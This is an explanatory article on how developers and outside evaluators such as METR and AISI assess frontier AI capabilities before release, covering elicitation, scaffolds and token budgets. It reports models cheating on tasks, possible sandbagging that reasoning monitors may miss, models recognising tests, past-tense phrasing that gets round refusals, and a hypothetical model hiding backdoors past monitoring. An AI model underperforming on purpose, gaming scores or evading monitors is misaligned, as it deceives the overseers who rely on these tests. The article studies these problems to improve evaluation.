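# Completeness of capability assessments of advanced AI systems before release

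## What a capability assessment before release is and how it is done

A capability assessment is the procedure by which the developer of an AI system, sometimes with the help of outside evaluators, estimates what the system can do before releasing it. The systems assessed are general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code and, with suitable software, can operate a computer for hours on their own. Their abilities emerge from training on enormous amounts of data rather than being programmed one by one. Developers cannot always predict which abilities a training run will produce, so they test the model by giving it tasks.

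Much of this testing concerns abilities that could do serious harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, assessments typically cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Many developers tie the results to their release decisions through published safety frameworks, which set out in advance which abilities would call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If the tests place a model below the threshold for extra safeguards,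 the developer can release it on an *inability argument*, which is the argument that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. An ability that the tests missed would defeat that argument, and quite possibly nobody would notice until someone used it.

### The basic terms

A system's *capability* is what it can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, while its *propensity* is how it tends to behave. The difference matters because developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Researchers have got round refusals by methods as simple as putting the request in the past tense. Testers therefore often use a *helpful-only* version of the model, which has had little or no training in refusing.

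*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Testers reword the instructions, add tools, train the model further on similar tasks, or let it use more computing power. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance they drew out and the best that anyone could have drawn out. Its size is hard to know because testers observe only the performance they drew out.

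On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. For it to repair a computer program, other software has to run the commands it writes, return the error messages, record what it has already tried and start the next round. This surrounding software is called the *scaffold*, or harness. A strong model with a poor scaffold may fail at tasks it could easily do with a better one.

Developers count text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *token budget* caps how much the model may read and write in one attempt, including its working notes. Because processing each token takes computing power, the budget also limits how much computing power the model can use on the problem.

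### Why failures prove less than successes

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a certain type of web server. A single break-in shows that it can, but a failure shows only that the model did not manage it with the instructions, scaffold and budget they used. To conclude that the model cannot do it, they must also assume that they tried as hard and as skilfully as anyone who will later get hold of the model, and the test result itself does not support that assumption.

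Chance is one reason a model may fail every attempt at a task it can sometimes do. A model that succeeds in 45% of its attempts will still fail five times in a row about once in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05). Five failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate of up to 45%. With *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* once *n* is reasonably large, so it takes about 300 failed attempts to bring it down to 1%. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running more attempts, at least on cheap tasks, but that does not correct for a bad set-up. More attempts in a poor scaffold only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs in that scaffold.

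Successes need some scrutiny too. A model may have seen the answers during training, guessed them from the form of a multiple-choice question, or tampered with the scoring. Testers can usually examine how a suspicious success came about, but they have much less to inspect when a model does not succeed.

Joshua Clymer suggests a way to judge whether testers tried hard enough in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. For misuse by people, he compares the testers' labour and skill with those of the likely attackers. A *red team* (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and its members are probably more skilled, so the terrorists probably cannot get anything out of the model that the team cannot.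 The comparison fails for a model that thousands of researchers will keep improving for years, since no red team can match all of them. Clymer proposes forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. This works while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still react, but it helps little once other people have copies.

Testers can get less out of a model than later users do. They may allow it too little computing power, or give it worse tools than users will build for it. The model may have a *latent capability*, an ability that does not show under the test conditions, or in the worst case it may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming. Testers may also not think to test a use that later turns out to matter.

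### Four steps from a feared harm to a number

Clymer says he does not know how to draw an exact line between capabilities and propensities, so he offers a working definition. He defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the damage a model will do in a given deployment, on some chosen measure of risk. This definition is demanding. Most published scores estimate how well a model did with one particular set-up, which is not enough evidence to treat them as upper bounds.

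He divides the work into four steps, which one of his examples illustrates. A company lets a model write much of its software and fears that the model will hide backdoors in the code. The company first *specifies a risk metric*, here a figure proportional to the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole deployment. It then *constructs a proxy task*, a safe or simpler substitute for the real task. In this case, the proxy is a collection of programming problems in which the model has to get a backdoor past the company's monitoring. Next it *elicits capabilities* by having a red team prompt the model towards its most promising attacks. Finally it *extrapolates*, using statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate for the real deployment.

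An assessment can lose information at every stage. For example, a count of backdoors misses password leaks and gives a trivial backdoor the same weight as a disastrous one. The limits of the chosen metric carry over into every later stage. Even very thorough elicitation, if applied to the wrong task, produces an accurate result that nobody needs.

For weapons, the proxy is perhaps the least reliable part of an assessment, because testers cannot ask a model to help build a weapon and then check whether it works. They use substitutes, such as exam questions on biology or the planning of harmless laboratory procedures. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods. The quickest is to run the new model on the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers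 that it is no more dangerous. In the second method, experts identify a bottleneck, meaning something that normally stops people from carrying out the attack, and testers check whether the model removes it. For a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, the bottleneck might be practical laboratory skill. The most ambitious method is to simulate a large part of the threat. Novices carry out a stand-in for the laboratory work, some with access to the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

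The comparison with an older model can repeat any mistake in the older assessment. A bottleneck test is only as reliable as the experts' judgement of where the bottleneck lies. Simulation doesn't require that judgement, but it takes a lot of time and many participants. With too few participants, random variation can hide a real effect.

The danger in the third step is that the model does worse in the test than it would elsewhere. Sandbagging is one possible explanation. Clymer also mentions a learned aversion to harmful tasks, which may survive the developer's attempts to train it out, and a habit of imitating people. Imitation can hurt performance because models often do best when they work in ways that no person would. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model that copied the humans' method might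 well do worse. Much of Clymer's essay is about the demanding conditions under which elicitation yields a true upper bound.

Extrapolating from test scores can overstate a model's capability in real use, because real work is messier than test tasks, or understate it, because users have years to find better methods. I know of no general rule for weighing these effects against each other, and evaluators mostly rely on experience with earlier models.

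### Who tests, for how long and with what access

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on the day it released the model in September. The card covers weapons, AI research, cyberattacks, the model's safeguards and its conduct as an agent. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relied largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the category for help with novel weapons. If Anthropic underestimated Mythos 5.1, it has probably underestimated Opus 5.5 too.

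Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and some independence, but there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide, and they work in a hurry. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, one of these organisations, says that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days for its work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and received four, after it had already reduced the scope of that work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

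Evaluators' access to a model varies, as does the time they get. They usually have at least API access, the same interface that paying customers' software uses. They may also get to read the model's reasoning, the notes it writes before answering, or to use a helpful-only version. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had API access to Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and used five tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic did not pay for the work and could review and edit the summary.

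METR had longer and deeper access than usual when it worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 on a different question, how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could draw on data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so readers have to take more on trust. Evaluators and developers disagree about how much access evaluators ought to have.

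Training produces a series of *checkpoints*, saved versions of the model at successive stages. Outside evaluators often have to start with an early checkpoint because the final version does not exist yet, and their findings may not hold for the released version.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, illustrates all of this and is documented in unusual detail. METR asked whether the model, or anything OpenAI was likely to build in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or could acquire money and computers, keep itself running and evade attempts to shut it down. METR left out weapons, persuasion, other misuse and the model's alignment (whether its goals match its developer's). It also left out sabotage inside an AI company. It had assessed that risk for the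 previous model, GPT-5, but now thought that doing so might require much closer cooperation with the developer.

The work took under two weeks. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a version with visible reasoning the next day. It also sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained and used the model. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most important questions on the 10th. On the 11th OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th OpenAI warned that a bug might have distorted the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR obtained the published results after that warning, except for some findings on the early checkpoint. It sent OpenAI a first draft on the 14th.

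The main test used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. METR estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly from contractors who did the work. It then fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *time horizon*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about half an hour.

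METR then went looking for ways in which it might have set the figure too low. It had allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget ever, although part of the increase only made up for an interface that caused the scaffold to use more tokens per action. Beyond 5 million tokens the gains were modest. Seven tasks turned out to be faulty, in that they were ambiguous or required something the model had no means of doing. And in 14 of 385 runs the model had cheated its way to a score, which METR counted as failure. The estimate moves with each of these decisions:

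| Set-up or scoring | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min (95% interval: 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| With cheating scored as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| With both changes | about 5 h 15 min (2 h to 17.4 h) |
| With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a somewhat different set of tasks | under 1 h |

The last row shows how much the choice of scaffold can affect the result. If METR had used only Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for the model, it would have reported less than half the horizon it found with its own scaffold, probably because OpenAI had designed Codex for a different style of work. Nobody knows whether a third scaffold would have done better still; METR thought it possible but unlikely to change the conclusion.

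Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, was harder to rule out. METR expected that the model could easily recognise a METR task as a test. The evaluators used another model to monitor 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and read some of them themselves. They found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging, and the seven runs the monitor flagged were all false alarms. The same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial, so it could have missed some sandbagging here. METR called its evidence against sandbagging weak.

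To look six months ahead, the evaluators resampled their past data many times, each time estimating a growth rate and a starting point. They also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally good model in house 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR rounded its ceiling up to 20 hours and argued that even this would be below the dangerous level. It reasoned that if checking AI-written code in detail takes a person more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, a company that checks its code cannot become ten times as fast. This argument would not hold for a company that stopped checking, and the projection would fail if progress broke from its trend, which METR said it could not rule out.

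Much of the assessment depended on statements by OpenAI that METR did not verify and assumed were true. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence against METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Reading the model's reasoning is a good way to look for sandbagging only if training has not taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. The premise that METR tried as hard as anyone later would to bring out the model's abilities also depends on OpenAI having held back no better method.

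OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

METR has since tested stronger models. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final checkpoint and its raw reasoning, though it considered none of the time horizons it measured robust. Its report describes the process much more briefly. In September it found moderate gains in Opus 5.5 over Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*.

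### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. They hold that current methods give unreliable results for both capabilities and propensities. "Evaluation gap" is broader than "elicitation gap", which covers only performance that testers failed to draw out, because an evaluation gap can also arise when a test overstates the model's real-world performance.

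Capability assessments before release have three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let models reach correct answers through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Second, models can lower their scores by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which researchers have observed in experiments. Third, a proper test of some dangerous abilities might require the model to take part in the dangerous activity itself.

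Even a sound benchmark may predict little about behaviour in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. This finding concerns propensity more than capability, but a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the increase in errors.

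No set of tests can anticipate every way a model might fail, because people find so many uses for it. For example, developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests, but rephrasing a request in the past tense was enough to get past the training.

Bengio and colleagues also judge that reliable testing before release became harder over the year before their report, as models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the abilities of publicly available models as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, nevertheless told NPR that test results remain among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

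## How the computing allowed in a test limits what it finds

An AI agent works on a task in rounds. Every round uses tokens, and later rounds tend to use more because the model reads a longer record of its earlier work. When the total reaches the token budget, the scaffold ends the attempt. If the agent hasn't produced a correct answer by then, the testers score a failure, whether it was making no progress or was one command away from finishing.

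Suppose attempt *i* would first produce a correct answer after *kᵢ* tokens. Under a limit of *B* tokens, it scores 1 if *kᵢ* ≤ *B* and 0 otherwise, and the test result is the average of these scores. An attempt that needs 12 million tokens scores 0 under a limit of 10 million, the same as an attempt that would never succeed.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six hacking tasks that AISI estimated would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model solved five of them every time but not the sixth, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too.

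Testers cap the computing a model can use to keep tests affordable and results comparable. These caps did little harm with older models, which lost track of what they had done and struggled to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models began to benefit more from larger budgets around November 2025.

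### Hacking tasks with larger budgets

For the March study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that runs its own tests of models' hacking skills. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of the agent's loop. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that condenses the earlier parts of the record.

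Older and newer models both did better with more tokens, and the newer ones gained more. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so these tasks would have been counted as unsolved in a test capped at 10 million.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols:

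*s*(*B*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *B*

Here *s* is the success rate at budget *B*, *a* is a constant that sets the level, and *b* is the gain in *s* from a tenfold increase in budget. Doubling the budget adds about 0.3*b*, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3.

In an example with invented numbers, a model solves 4% of a set of hard hacking tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt and 16% with 10 million, so *b* is 12 percentage points. The developer caps its test at 10 million tokens per attempt and reports 16%. A user would get 28% with 100 million tokens and 40% with a billion. If the developer requires extra safeguards at 20%, the model passes as safe, although it would reach that threshold with about 22 million tokens per attempt.

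The straight line can't continue forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and it may flatten well before that. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions with Elo scores, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. The solutions improved over the whole range, but at the largest budgets each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain. Extending the line far beyond the tested budgets therefore risks overestimating the model.

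The March study also had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The pattern is not equally strong in all tests. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mainly on software tasks, it saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

### A simulated attack at 10 and 100 million tokens

Most of AISI's hacking tasks are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model finds a weakness in one system and retrieves a hidden string of text. A real attack chains many such steps across several machines. To test for this, AISI builds simulated computer networks called *cyber ranges*. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

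Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and averaged 22 steps. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps. No model has completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so testers who capped attempts at 10 million would have reported that no model could carry out the attack.

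The comparison between the two budgets is more reliable for some models than for others. The averages for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are based on 10 attempts each over the whole range of budgets. Those for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 are based on 15 attempts each up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that.

In April AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve with more than 100 million tokens. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range that no model had completed before. The newer checkpoint's average progress levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high number of steps but short of completion, so more tokens alone would probably not have made its failed attempts succeed, at least in that scaffold.

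In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the median run's price per token, $50 pays for about 22 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would probably have made most or all of the 12 attempts fail.

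The range had automated defences but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so these successes do not show that the model could break into any protected company. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do on this range, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve on it.

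### Why a fixed cap removes the longest tasks first

Long tasks need more tokens. To find out how many more, AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and looked up the cheapest successful attempt by any model on each. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the results follow a power law:

*T* ≈ *c* · *h*^α

A task needs *T* = *c* · *h*^α tokens, where *h* is the time a skilled person needs, *c* is a constant, and α is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if α is 0.7, and twice as many if α is 1.

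As a rough guide, AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, a one-hour task at millions and a week's work at billions. These figures can only be loose illustrations, because they rise faster than the fitted law allows. With an exponent of at most 1, a one-hour task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

The law also gives the longest task that an agent can finish under a given cap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a one-hour task takes at least 2 million tokens and that α is 1. Under a cap of 10 million tokens, a model would score zero on every task longer than five hours, however capable it is. Raising the cap to 100 million tokens would raise the limit to 50 hours. If α were 0.7, the same tenfold increase would multiply the limit by about 27.

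This may also explain the logarithmic relation. If a test contains as many tasks of 1 to 10 hours as of 10 to 100 hours, and so on, each tenfold increase in the budget brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. The slope *b* then depends partly on the mix of tasks the testers chose, so a slope measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another.

AISI has checked the power law only for software and hacking, individual tasks scatter widely around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The law also leaves out tasks that no model solved, because they have no successful attempt to count. If models failed some of these tasks for lack of tokens, the law probably understates how many tokens the longest tasks need.

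### The June 2026 study beyond hacking

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effect extends to other fields. *Inference compute* is the computing a model uses while it works, rather than during training. The team, based mostly at AISI, tested three successive versions of Claude Opus and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks. The six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team also included existing results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

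All six models in the main experiment ran in the same simple scaffold with compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary. They could submit an answer, receive a reply and try again, up to 999 times. In half the attempts, the reply indicated whether the answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts per task with each type of reply. On the benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

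The team compared the scores at their own budgets with the scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
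| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair and extension) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (in the benchmark's own points) |

Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end of that range. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the team used only 12 problems and the reported margin of error, 11.0 points, is almost as large as the gain.

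The gains in software are small because the study measures them from a budget that is already large. Software evaluations often allow many millions of tokens, so most of the improvement happens before the study's extra budget begins. AISI's summary of the same work starts from a lower budget. There, a tenfold increase, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the budget stopped at 5 million, was about 22%. A tester who capped the software benchmarks at 1 million tokens would therefore still underestimate performance considerably.

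Readers of published scores often cannot tell how much computing a test allowed. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

The study also found that newer models solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens. Much of their advantage therefore appears only at large token budgets. A low cap can make an old and a new model look closer than they are, which leads to underestimates of how fast AI is improving.

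AISI measured the effect of the token budget on models' time horizons at an 80% success rate on its hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

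The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In May the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million cap, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It keeps the low cap so that it can compare results over time, and accepts that the resulting figures understate what the models can do. Progress is also uneven, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

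### Why it helps to be able to check the work

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and correct the fault. An agent that tries to break into a server can tell whether it got in. An agent that answers a medical question has no such check, so it can only reread its answer with the same knowledge that produced it.

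Humanity's Last Exam provides the clearest evidence for the effect of feedback, because the models and questions stayed the same and only the feedback changed. Repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. Without feedback, models can also abandon a good answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench, where models often did this. A user without an answer key would face the same problem.

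Other possible causes of the HealthBench plateau are that the models lack the medical knowledge or that the scaffold suits the questions poorly. How testers divide the tokens also matters. Splitting the same total number of tokens among ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the share of HealthBench cases above the pass mark from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the same change added only about 3 points, and some of the newest models did worse.

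Part of the HealthBench rise is probably luck in the grading. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks were noisy, so some of the best-of-ten marks are likely to be too generous. McFadyen and colleagues reject this explanation because the errors went in both directions, but such errors cancel out only in an average, not when the testers keep just the highest mark. To benefit from whatever gain is real, a user would also need a way to recognise the best of the ten answers.

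None of the seven benchmarks covers biological or chemical weapons. If AISI's explanation is right, a low cap should distort a hacking test more than a test of biological advice, unless the model can check its advice with software or a user reports laboratory results to it.

### What large budgets cost and when the cost matters

In the March study, an average attempt at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. At $10 per attempt, making five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. Under the logarithmic relation, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so further gains become increasingly expensive.

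Time may be the tighter constraint. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. Outside evaluators often get two weeks or less for testing. They can run attempts in parallel, but a bug that forces them to start again could use up much of that time.

Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). The paper introduces a tool that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI is also trying to forecast performance at large budgets from smaller runs, but these forecasts could be wrong when the ranking of methods changes as the budget grows. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a new way of organising agents trailed the strongest rival on all four tasks of a programming benchmark at a quarter of the token budget, but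 led on all four at the full budget.

Irregular proposes using *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to guide how much to spend. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest, but a test at that budget may not reveal everything the model can do. An attacker who needs to get into only one particular network might be willing to spend more.

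Some results may be too expensive to matter much for certain threats. If a model can carry out an attack only with an enormous budget, a lone criminal with little money is unlikely to use it that way, so the score at a small budget is a better measure of that danger. McFadyen and colleagues similarly note that tests with large budgets help assess the threat from well-resourced attackers, while tests with small budgets help assess misuse by people with fewer resources. They recommend reporting scores across the whole range of budgets to cover both.

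The argument from expense is weak at the budgets in these studies. The median successful attack on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, an amount many individuals could afford. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding software, a task that would take an engineer weeks. At about the same price per token as the Zero Energy attack, those tokens would cost around $2,300. An attacker also pays for only one target, while an evaluator pays to run the whole set of tasks several times for every new model. Prices per token are falling, so an attack that is too expensive for most people when a model comes out may become affordable while the model is still in use.

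## How tools and agent software change what a model can do

A large token budget helps a model only if the scaffold lets it use the tokens well. A model whose scaffold discards its earlier conclusions can use millions of tokens working them out again.

### The parts of a scaffold

The core of every agent scaffold is a loop that carries out the model's actions and returns the results to it. ReAct, one of the two scaffolds METR uses for most of its time-horizon measurements, is little more than this loop.

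Tools determine which actions the model can take and how well it can check its own work. Common ones are a command line, file editors, search engines and web browsers.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the record of a long task exceeds this limit, the scaffold may delete the oldest part, summarise it (compaction) or end the attempt. Some scaffolds also keep a memory outside the window, such as a file of notes that the model can reread later.

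The scaffold also supplies much of the prompt. Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds made by Anthropic and OpenAI, add long sets of standing instructions, such as to keep a to-do list. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which lists the components of modern scaffolds, also mentions written guides to particular kinds of task.

Some scaffolds call the model several times for a single step. Claude Code can start *sub-agents* to search the code or plan the next steps. In *repeated sampling*, the scaffold collects several answers from the model and chooses one by vote or rating. METR's other main scaffold, Triframe, combines these ideas. Before every action, one sub-agent suggests a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

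### One puzzle game with and without memory

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games on a grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold, the software used to run the model. In OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

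The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

OpenAI changed two settings to keep the model's reasoning and to compact old messages instead of deleting them. The model then spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Its score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Both changes only helped the model keep what it had already seen and thought, without giving it new tools or hints about the rules.

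A few months earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had attributed scores of 0.43% and 0.18% to the models' errors, such as mistaking an unfamiliar game for one from their training. The scaffold may have caused some of these errors, because a model that cannot reread its reasoning is more likely to lose a correct idea.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores. However, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

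| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. These came from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap was still 36 points. With reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The run with the better score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

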